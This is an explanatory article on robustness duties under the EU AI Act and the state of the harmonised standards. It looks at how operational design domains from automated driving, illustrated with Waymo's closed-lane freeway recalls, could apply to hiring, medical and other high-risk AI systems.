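# Operational design domains and robustness to distribution shift in AI conformity standards

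## What the AI Act requires and where the standards stand

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its heaviest duties fall on the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and software inside medical devices. One of those duties is robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings are messier than the ones its engineers worked with. The Act covers robustness in a few general sentences and leaves the technical detail to European standards, most of which are still in preparation. One way to make the duty testable is to tie every claim of robustness to written conditions of use. This idea comes from automated driving, where a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as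 a dry motorway in daylight.

Under the AI Act, the *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer*, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the system under its own authority. Most of the robustness duties fall on the provider, but the deployer is usually the one who finds out whether the system is robust.

### The legal text

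Article 15 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Under its fourth paragraph, the systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its operating environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which can include redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

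The Act's next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks. A dirty camera lens is a robustness problem, whereas a sticker designed to fool the camera is a cybersecurity problem, even if both cause the same wrong output. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the legal terms with the research vocabulary and interprets both paragraphs as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

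The Act doesn't quantify these requirements. It sets no limit on how much accuracy a system may lose in fog, and it doesn't list the errors a provider must consider. "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" also imply somewhat different requirements, since the first suggests a level proportionate to the use and the second suggests the best anyone could manage.

Article 9, on risk management, partly fills the gap. The provider must define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them before it reaches the market. If the provider chose the thresholds after seeing the results, it could always choose ones that the system passes.

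Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect. They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the instructions might state that the provider tested it on adults' images from two makes of scanner and that accuracy falls on images from portable machines.

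*Intended purpose* is an important term here. The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Recital 75, in the Act's preamble, mentions fail-safe plans, which are mechanisms that safely interrupt a system "when operation takes place outside certain predetermined boundaries". A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. Still, the legal text already contains most of what a written domain of use needs: conditions the provider specifies, thresholds the provider fixes in advance, a warning to the deployer about what lies beyond them, and a suggestion in the recital that the system might stop there.

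It also leaves the provider with a lot of control over the test it has to pass. A narrow intended purpose makes the test easy, and these three articles don't specify how much detail a provider must give when describing the conditions, or how far beyond those conditions it must look. One would expect a technical standard to help with both questions.

### Distribution, distribution shift and perturbation

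"Errors, faults or inconsistencies" lumps together things that statisticians and test engineers keep apart, and the standards work uses the more exact words.

A *distribution* describes how often each possible value, or combination of values, occurs. For example, a post office machine that reads handwritten postcodes receives some 4s with open tops and some with closed tops. The share of each among a year's letters is part of the distribution of the machine's inputs. If *x* is the image of a digit and *y* is the digit the writer meant, the full distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each pair.

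*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of the data on which engineers built or tested a system and that of the data it meets in use:

P_test(*x*, *y*) ≠ P_use(*x*, *y*)

Suppose the post office bought its machine from a firm that had trained it on American envelopes, and then installed it in Germany. Many Germans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which Americans easily mistake for a 7. Because P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*), a shift can change the mix of shapes (P(*x*)), the digit that a given shape represents (P(*y* | *x*)), or both, as the German 1 does.

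A *perturbation* is a defined change that a tester makes to an input or operating condition to check whether the system's behaviour stays acceptable. One example is blurring every scanned envelope by a fixed amount to imitate rain damage. The tester applies the blur to each envelope separately and knows exactly what has changed. A distribution shift is a change in the letters as a whole, and it can occur even if no single envelope looks unusual.

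Once the provider has chosen a perturbation, it can put numbers on the thresholds that Article 9 requires. Suppose the machine reads 99 of 100 clean postcodes correctly and 96 of 100 blurred ones, a drop of three percentage points. If the provider had set the largest acceptable drop at two points, the machine fails. Even a pass would not have shown the German post office whether the machine can read digits written with upstrokes.

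This is why general definitions of robustness are of limited use. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards for the Act, argues instead that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim about it is meaningful only when it is clear which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what"), which perturbations the system must withstand ("robustness to what") and where it operates. According to the paper, the use case, the data and the model determine which perturbations are relevant, and therefore which tests and metrics to use. The post office example suggests that this is right, and that a claim is hard to check if it omits any of these three details.

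### Harmonised standards and the Commission's request

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, EU product legislation has since 1985 set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to such standards. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if the review is positive, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider who follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities treat the system as complying with the corresponding legal requirements.

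The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A provider whose quality management system fully meets a cited standard still has to show robustness by other means. Harmonised standards are also voluntary. A provider may rely on its own evidence instead, but then has to persuade whoever assesses the system that the evidence is good enough, without agreed criteria for judging it.

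The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, which had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. It issued the first request in 2023, before the Act was law, and an amended one in 2025. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for experts to join the work, lists record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as items three to seven. On robustness, the request is close to Article 15. It calls for specifications that take account of relevant sources of errors, faults and inconsistencies and of the system's interactions with its environment, with particular attention to feedback loops in systems that keep learning.

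According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the request also recognises a need for at least a range of technical options, which providers can weigh in light of a system's purpose. The paper objects that the planned standards are "horizontal", meaning that one text has to serve every sector, and do not yet offer that level of detail. Public descriptions of the drafts partly support this. For example, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 4: Accuracy* describes a document of terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that "is not specific to any particular sector". An earlier description of the joint text on accuracy and robustness, in *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2* from DIN, the German standards institute, included high-level requirements and a method for fitting them to specific stakeholders, domains or applications. Anything like an operational design domain would naturally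 belong in such a method. The newer descriptions no longer mention the method, and whether the text still contains it is not public.

The European Commission does not write the standards itself. According to its *General FAQ*, its officials attend the committee's meetings as counsellors and observers, to keep the drafts in line with the Act and to catch quality problems early. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission counted seven such officials and said that none of them helps draft the standards. Once a standard is finished, the Commission can refuse to cite it if it falls short.

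### The dates and the delays

The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), which its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already warned in 2024 that writing a technical standard from scratch can take a long time. In October 2025, as an exceptional measure, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked the committee to set up a small drafting group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

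On 29 May 2026, the Council and the Parliament adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and law enforcement, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

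So far the Commission has cited one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management. It announced the citation on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The other standards were still in development then, although by late October CEN-CENELEC's news page had an item on the committee's October meeting in Winterthur with the phrase "final stretch" in its headline.

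A draft European standard goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the enquiry on EN 18286 closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and the draft failed to get the approval it needed. The standard was cited a little under nine months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, a robustness standard would have to finish its enquiry by about mid-March 2027 to be in place on 2 December. Enquiries usually last around three months, so this one would have to open around the turn of the year. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and a draft that passes its vote the first time could go faster. But providers also need time to apply a standard once they have it.

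If suitable harmonised standards do not arrive, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which also carry a presumption of conformity. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on standard-setting that would clarify when it may use common specifications and set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission has not announced a common specification for robustness.

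### One number, two subjects

The robustness draft has changed number. It belongs to the AI trustworthiness framework, EN 18229, which the committee is writing in several parts. Until mid-2026, prEN 18229-2 (the prefix "prEN" marks a draft) covered accuracy and robustness. That number now refers to the transparency draft, and robustness is in Part 5.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 | Since August 2026 |
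|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | Logging |
| Part 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Transparency |
| Part 3 | – | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| Part 4 | – | – | Accuracy |
| Part 5 | – | – | Robustness |

The February column follows ETUC's newsletter, which reported that the working group was reviewing the last requests for changes to the joint accuracy and robustness text on 28 and 30 January, and that a final version was about to go to the Commission. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the Serbian standards institute opened a project in March for a Part 3 covering both transparency and human oversight, so the first part was already being split up. The July column comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet that lists no part for accuracy or robustness.

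Both subjects returned on 4 August 2026, the starting date DIN gives for its projects on *Part 4: Accuracy* and *Part 5: Robustness*. Neither has a draft on sale. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that Part 1 went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and DIN dates the draft of *Part 3: Human oversight* (2026) to September. Part 5 is therefore formally behind Parts 1 and 3. Work on it is probably not starting from scratch, though, because the joint text had been through a round of comments and was on its way to the Commission half a year earlier.

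The committee does not seem to have said publicly why it split the draft. The new parts cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, in the same order as items three to seven of the Commission's request. The committee may have wanted one part per item so that the Commission could assess and cite each separately, and finished parts would not have to wait for the rest. That is an inference from the numbering, and something in the content of the robustness text may equally have delayed it.

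Some sources still use the old numbering. On DIN's site, *Part 2* (2026) is titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract describes a document on transparency. DIN lists a draft for January 2027, and anyone who orders it to learn about robustness will most likely receive the transparency text.

### What an outsider can read

ETUC notes in its newsletter that all the committee's ongoing projects are confidential. A draft becomes visible when it reaches enquiry. The Greek standards body put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website during the enquiry on quality management. A free sample of the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has been available since that draft went to enquiry in May 2026. For Part 5, only a title, a project number and a starting date are public, so any statement about what the European standard will require on robustness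 is second-hand for now.

Two documents on the same subject are publicly available. The first is the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the third part of a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Written by the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, it sets out how to use statistical methods for this assessment. The draft recommends these methods because they can explore widely across the range of inputs a network could receive and are easy to combine with other ways of assessing robustness. The ballot on the draft ran until 27 April 2026.

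Following this international document gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission neither requested nor cited it. It also covers only neural networks, whereas Article 15 covers all high-risk AI systems. Europe can adopt international standards, as the JRC pointed out, so European standards may still include some of its content. Meanwhile, it describes in detail how specialists think robustness should be measured.

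The other is a guide to robustness from AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, for providers who have to prepare before the standards exist. AESIA says the guide is not legally binding and promises to revise it as the standards develop and after the Digital Omnibus. The version in circulation still refers to prEN 18229-2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness. Its practical advice may well stay useful longer than that reference, but readers should check its dates and numbers against newer sources.

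Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that studies lobbying, has challenged the secrecy of the drafting. It asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. The Commission answered in August 2025 that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. The organisation then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and argued that a few large companies dominate the work. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and quoted the Commission's explanation that members share the minutes among themselves but cannot release them to the public because of data protection and copyright.

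The European Commission defended the arrangement by describing standardisation as a private, market-driven activity that works by consensus. It accepted that it must monitor the process closely and judge the outcome, but maintained that it cannot interfere in the technical content so long as the standards follow EU law. This division of labour is coherent, but it fits poorly with the standards' legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since its 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction*, and in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, her letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's President, that the Court took no position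 on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing the AI standards work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission. If it acts on this one soon, outsiders may be able to follow the work on Part 5 while the committee can still change the text. Otherwise they will have to wait for the enquiry.

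## How automated driving uses operational design domains, and what carries over

The European text on robustness is still confidential, but engineers in automated driving have worked with written conditions of use for years, and much of what they wrote is public. They could hope to show that a car drives itself safely on certain roads in certain weather, but not everywhere, so they needed an agreed way to write down those conditions.

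### The definition and the taxonomy

An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". This is the usual definition, and it comes from SAE J3016, in which SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, sets out the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, repeats the definition and adds that the conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. Because the definition applies to single features, one car can have several domains, such as a wide one for parking and a narrow one for motorways.

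The domain also separates the top two levels of automation. A level 4 system drives without human help inside its domain, while a level 5 system would do so anywhere. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing these domains, therefore treats the level 5 domain as unlimited (ISO, 2023).

ISO 34503 has a taxonomy with three main branches:

- **Scenery** covers whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, signs and the road surface. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery too.
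- **Environmental conditions** are weather, particles in the air, light and, less obviously, network connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

A developer can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another one, for example by allowing rain only at lower speeds. The boundaries must be objective, so a limit on rain would be stated in millimetres per hour rather than with the word "heavy".

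The ISO 14812 vocabulary for intelligent transport systems illustrates *operational design domain* with a hypothetical feature that drives only on freeways with full access control, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, and on roads in optimal condition, with good lane markings and no construction. The freeway, lane markings and absence of construction are scenery, the weather is an environmental condition, and the slow traffic is a dynamic element.

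### What the domain does

A developer first uses the domain to limit its safety claim. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer should demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions. If it can't, it may have to restrict the conditions further. For example, a company whose cars perform well by day but badly at night can exclude night driving and make a narrower claim it can support.

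The domain also determines what to test. ASAM, which writes technical standards for the car industry, contrasts a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes with a "motorway chauffeur" that drives only on dry, divided four-lane motorways. Tests of the shuttle need to include pedestrians and cyclists, which tests of the chauffeur can mostly leave out. Under ISO 34503, engineers build a scenario by starting from the domain, choosing behaviours for the vehicle and other road users, and adding events such as a lorry cutting in. They must then check how much of the domain the whole set of scenarios covers. ISO also considers it important to test outside the domain, to check whether the system switches off when it should.

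Finally, the operational design domain is used while the vehicle is driving. The vehicle has to detect when current conditions fall outside the domain, and then either hand control to a human driver or reach a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped safely at the side of the road. ISO 34503 calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the current operational domain, and the conditions in the place where it will work the target operational domain.

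According to ISO, a car will meet conditions outside its design domain, because in practice no written domain covers everything that a real place can produce. ISO therefore requires objective boundaries and fallback manoeuvres. The standard is less clear on whether the design domain should be larger than the real environment. It describes the real environment as often the larger of the two, but a few sentences later it expects the design domain to contain the real environment. A city would want its robotaxis to have a design domain that covers all its real conditions, but it will usually get a smaller one. ISO 34503 also standardises how the boundary is described but leaves the requirements for monitoring conditions out of its scope, so the developer has to work out how the car will detect that it has crossed the boundary.

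### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It started offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Its domain for the state is public, because the company attached it to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities commission. It is much wider than the sample in ISO 14812:

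| | ISO 14812 sample | Waymo in California |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways with full access control | All types, including freeways, city streets and car parks, within a mapped area |
| Roadworks | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Weather | Fair | All, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Speed | Low-speed traffic | All speed limits |
| Time of day | Not mentioned | All hours |

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on six occasions and drove past them into planned work zones, according to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled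 A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The company paused its freeway rides nationwide and brought them back gradually from late July.

The corrections were not enough. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The next day, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were forming a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*).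 Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

The company's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury. The recall seems to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. For now, the remedy is to keep them off freeways.

A freeway is in the same place on Waymo's map at noon and at midnight with two lanes coned off, but the published domain doesn't specify whether it includes the freeway with lanes closed. If "all roadway types" includes roads with roadworks, Waymo was claiming that its cars could handle closures, and they could not. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict its cars around certain road features, and says they can reach a minimal risk condition when they meet anything outside their current limits. If closed lanes were outside those limits, the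 cars should have noticed and stopped somewhere safe, but they didn't. The published domain is a summary, and Waymo's internal specification may well be more exact.

An explicit exclusion like the one in ISO 14812 would have made the claim clearer, but it would not have kept the cars out of the roadworks, because the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. Recognising a hazard isn't always enough either. In an earlier recall, Waymo disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross.

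This is probably why the remedy excludes all freeways. A car can obey "freeways without roadworks" only if it recognises roadworks, but it can obey "no freeways" with just a map. The DMV and Waymo both chose the limit that the cars could be relied on to keep, even though it also ruled out many miles of freeway where nothing was wrong. Before its cars can drive those miles again, Waymo has to show the DMV that they can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

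Some limits on where a car can drive are set by official order rather than by driving conditions. New California rules let emergency officials order driverless cars to leave an active emergency zone within two minutes, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Developers can't specify the locations of future emergencies in a domain, so they can only specify that such orders will come and make sure the cars obey them.

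Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its vehicles could still have a serious weakness at lane closures, because an average over the whole domain is weak evidence about a rare condition within it. In January, Waymo said its published comparison used human crash rates on surface streets, which would make it even weaker evidence about freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by an older system.

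### Into European AI standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) borrowed the term for aircraft. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses *operational domain* for the whole AI-based system and *operational design domain* for the machine-learning component inside it. Suppose a landing aid uses a camera to find the runway. The system's domain might be daylight approaches in visibility above five kilometres. The component receives only images, so its domain would have to cover properties such as brightness, the camera's angle to the runway and how much of the picture the runway fills. EASA asks for the distribution of such parameters as well as their range. Training images can span every visibility from five to fifty kilometres and still include very few from below ten.

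The two domains need not match. Engineers may train the component on a wider range of images than the aircraft will encounter, and the system may still work when the component fails, if another instrument takes over. Anyone who tests only the component still has to argue that the results hold for the system. The same distinction would help with a hospital's X-ray software, where good results on image files don't show that the system will work when a radiographer positions the patient badly.

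The term appeared early in the work for the AI Act. BSI's *NWIP trustworthiness characterisation*, a proposal for the European trustworthiness framework, refers to the draft Act of July 2022. Under the proposal, a provider would select criteria for each aspect of trustworthiness according to the system's context, and would justify the selection. That context includes the system's life cycle, its "intended domain of use" and its operational design domain. The operational design domain helps the provider decide which criteria apply, but the proposal doesn't use it to limit the resulting claim or to stop the system, as is done for cars. The proposal also doesn't explain how an operational design domain differs from an intended domain of use.

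Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) go further in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, proposing to apply the operational design domain to high-risk AI under the Act throughout its life cycle. They pair it with "behaviour competency", another term from automated driving, for what the system must be able to do in those conditions. Waymo's trouble suggests that the pairing is sensible. Responding correctly to a closed lane is a competency, so a list of operating regions such as "freeways" would not have revealed the problem.

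They argue, in part, that most AI systems will work in an "open context", which is complex and unpredictable, so people need some way to describe its boundaries. They also observe that common definitions of AI resemble the sense–plan–act cycle of robotics, on which automated driving is based. A car senses the road, plans a path and steers. The analogy works well for a warehouse robot but is rather loose for software that sorts job applications.

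### Hiring and benefits systems

Most conditions that affect a car are physical, and instruments can measure them. A program that ranks CVs has no comparable physical surroundings. It receives documents, and its accuracy depends on how people in a trade describe their work, which qualifications employers trust, and whether applicants have a chatbot polish their text. A program that assesses benefit claims depends on the current law and on living arrangements that may not fit any box on the form.

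Even so, a provider can write down some useful limits. It might record that it tested its CV ranker on applications in German for accounting and office jobs, sent as PDF or Word files between 2023 and 2025. Software can then check the language and file type of each application before ranking it. An employer that wants to hire nurses can see that the provider has no evidence that the ranker works for nursing jobs. The provider can also use the limits to choose edge cases to test, such as German CVs with English job titles. Handing over to a person is much easier than in driving, because an application outside the domain can wait over a weekend for a recruiter, while a handover in a car travelling at a hundred kilometres an hour has to happen within seconds.

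These limits look more exact than they are. Two applicants for the same accounting job might both submit a German CV in PDF, though one trained in Hamburg and the other in Damascus. Both are inside the domain, but the ranker may be far worse at assessing the second if its training data included few Syrian qualifications. The provider could add lines about where applicants trained, career changes and military service, but it has no agreed taxonomy for deciding when to stop. The committee behind ISO 34503 could draw on long shared experience of what matters on a road, whereas nobody has a comparable list for careers.

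Some changes don't show in the input. If an employer automates its bookkeeping and starts to value accountants who can deal with clients, the same CV deserves a different rank than it did a year earlier. In the terms of the previous section, P(*y* | *x*) has changed while *x* has not. A closed lane is marked by visible cones, but nothing in the CV marks this change, so detection methods that examine only the inputs cannot find it.

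Restricting the domain also raises a different problem when the conditions describe people. Keeping a robotaxi off the road in snow doesn't infringe anyone's rights, but if a provider excludes foreign qualifications or long career gaps because its ranker handles them badly, the exclusion falls mainly on migrants and parents. Sending those applications to a recruiter may be better than ranking them badly, but if the recruiter takes two weeks longer, the applicants are still at a disadvantage, which in some cases could amount to unlawful discrimination. The advice from York to narrow the conditions until the evidence suffices works well for cars, but in hiring the provider may have to improve the system instead.

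Waymo's list of physical conditions was also incomplete, and ISO expects every such list to be, so social systems differ only in degree, though the difference is large. These objections mostly weaken the inference that a system works on everything inside its limits. It is still fairly safe to infer that the provider has no evidence about what happens outside those limits and should not imply that it does. For a CV ranker, then, a stated domain is best read as a record of what the provider examined. A good average result inside that domain applies to a pool of applicants like the one in the test, and an employer with many Syrian applicants would need to see the results for that group separately.

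### Intended purpose

The intended purpose, a concept already in the AI Act, describes what a system is used for. For the CV ranker, it might be to help a recruiter decide which applicants for office jobs to interview. An operational design domain adds a description of the range of inputs and operating conditions in which the provider's results hold.

A system can easily be within its operational design domain but outside its intended purpose, or the reverse. An employer might run the ranker on the CVs of its current staff to decide whom to dismiss. Every document could be within the domain, but the provider never intended that use. Another employer might use the ranker for its intended purpose but receive a photograph of a handwritten CV, which is outside the domain. Similarly, Waymo's purpose of carrying passengers did not change when someone put out the cones.

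The purpose has more legal force because the provider sets it out in the instructions for use, which deployers have to follow. The purpose includes the conditions of use, so a provider can include its stated domain there, and deployers must then respect the domain's limits.

A provider that sets tight limits on a system's use must still consider what happens outside them. Article 9 requires it to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to attempt. A provider that knows applicants send photographs of their CVs must therefore consider what the ranker will do with the photographs and what happens to the people who sent them, even if it specifies "PDF and Word files only".

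## Writing down the conditions of use

A provider that ties a robustness claim to conditions of use has to describe those conditions in enough detail for someone else to check them. Developers of automated vehicles can start from the taxonomy in ISO 34503, but a company that makes software for hospitals or employers usually has to work out for itself which conditions matter.

In a hypothetical example, a tool flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those images first. Its stated domain is frontal images (taken from the front or back) of adults, from three models of scanner. The provider expects scanner A to supply 50% of the images, B 30% and C 20%. It tested the tool on 4,000 images in that mix, 400 of which showed a collapsed lung. The tool flagged 368 of the 400, so its *sensitivity* is 92%. It also wrongly flagged 360 of the other 3,600, so its *specificity*,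 the share of images without a collapsed lung that it correctly left unflagged, is 90%. Before the test, the provider decided that sensitivity may fall by at most four percentage points when conditions change, so the lowest acceptable sensitivity is 88%.

### Domains as bounded attributes

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, has a general format for describing conditions of use. In the draft of Part 2, which covers mathematical proofs of robustness, ISO/IEC (2022) defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. An attribute is any property that people or machines can distinguish, either a number, such as the width of an image in pixels, or a category, such as the language of a text. The attributes need clear definitions, and together they should be enough for the system to do its task.

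One of the draft's examples is a system that finds faces in pictures. The face must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, detection typically needs more than 70% of it to be visible, and performance degrades once the camera angle passes certain limits. An operator could check all of these conditions, but not the statement that the system tolerates partial obstructions "to some extent".

Part 2 calls a domain "bounded" if it contains a finite number of objects. All colour images of a given size form a bounded domain because each pixel has a limited number of possible values. Almost all of those images look like static, so this kind of bound is little help to a provider. A domain is useful because it limits individual attributes.

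Part 3, the draft on statistical methods, describes a domain as a set of bounded attributes and requires the organisation to document it. The description of the data can include ranges, categories, the expected distribution, file formats, missing values and noise. ISO/IEC acknowledges that choosing attributes is often not straightforward, and offers two routes. Engineers can work top-down, starting from the intended domain and breaking it into parts. For the X-ray tool, a radiologist might list the things that change an image, such as the patient's build and posture, the machine and the exposure. Engineers can also work bottom-up from problems in real data. If a hospital reports repeated false alarms caused by folds of skin, the provider discovers an attribute that nobody had listed. The draft recommends the top-down route at the start of a project and lets the provider adjust the domain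 after learning more.

Some researchers in aviation rely much more on the data. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, described domains through the data a component receives, where carmakers had used driving scenarios. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that domains written by experts are often incomplete, and they compute the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition *i* gives a new condition *x* a score α_i(*x*), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The scores combine as

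α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − α_i(*x*))

Two neighbours that each contribute 0.5 give a combined value of 0.75. The new condition is inside the domain if the combined value reaches a threshold. The engineers set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes only a small, documented share of genuine conditions.

The method can find relationships between attributes that an expert would miss. But someone has to choose which attributes to record, and the resulting domain mostly reflects where the data came from. If no hospital with elderly patients shared its images, the method would leave those patients outside the domain, whether or not the tool works for them.

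A more basic objection is that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operational domain, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. This applies more to the task than to the conditions of use. Nobody can write down in pixels what a collapsed lung looks like, but the patient's age and the scanner model are easy to record. Even a partial description of the conditions is useful if the provider claims nothing beyond it.

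### From attributes to test data

The provider first lists the attributes that affect results. Candidates come from experts and error reports, and experiments can narrow them down. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, describe a method that removes one combination of attributes from the training data, trains a model from scratch, and compares its results on test images with and without that combination. On satellite images of aircraft, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were right and the share of aircraft the model found. Season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the camera's maximum angle from the vertical affected neither. Each comparison requires training a new model, so a provider with a large model may have to settle for comparing its existing model's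 results across subgroups.

Next, the provider gives each attribute a range or a set of categories. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes an Airbus neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. It sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the network's 14 inputs, which are flight parameters such as speed, altitude and engine power. Separate ranges can still allow combinations that never occur or that nobody has tested. For example, an aircraft's landing speed may be normal in one wind but wrong in another. Engineers can therefore add rules that combine parameters.

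The third step is to state the expected mix of inputs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why with the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but neither result matches the accuracy expected in Germany. If they had reported results for cats and dogs separately, anyone could have calculated the overall accuracy for any mix.

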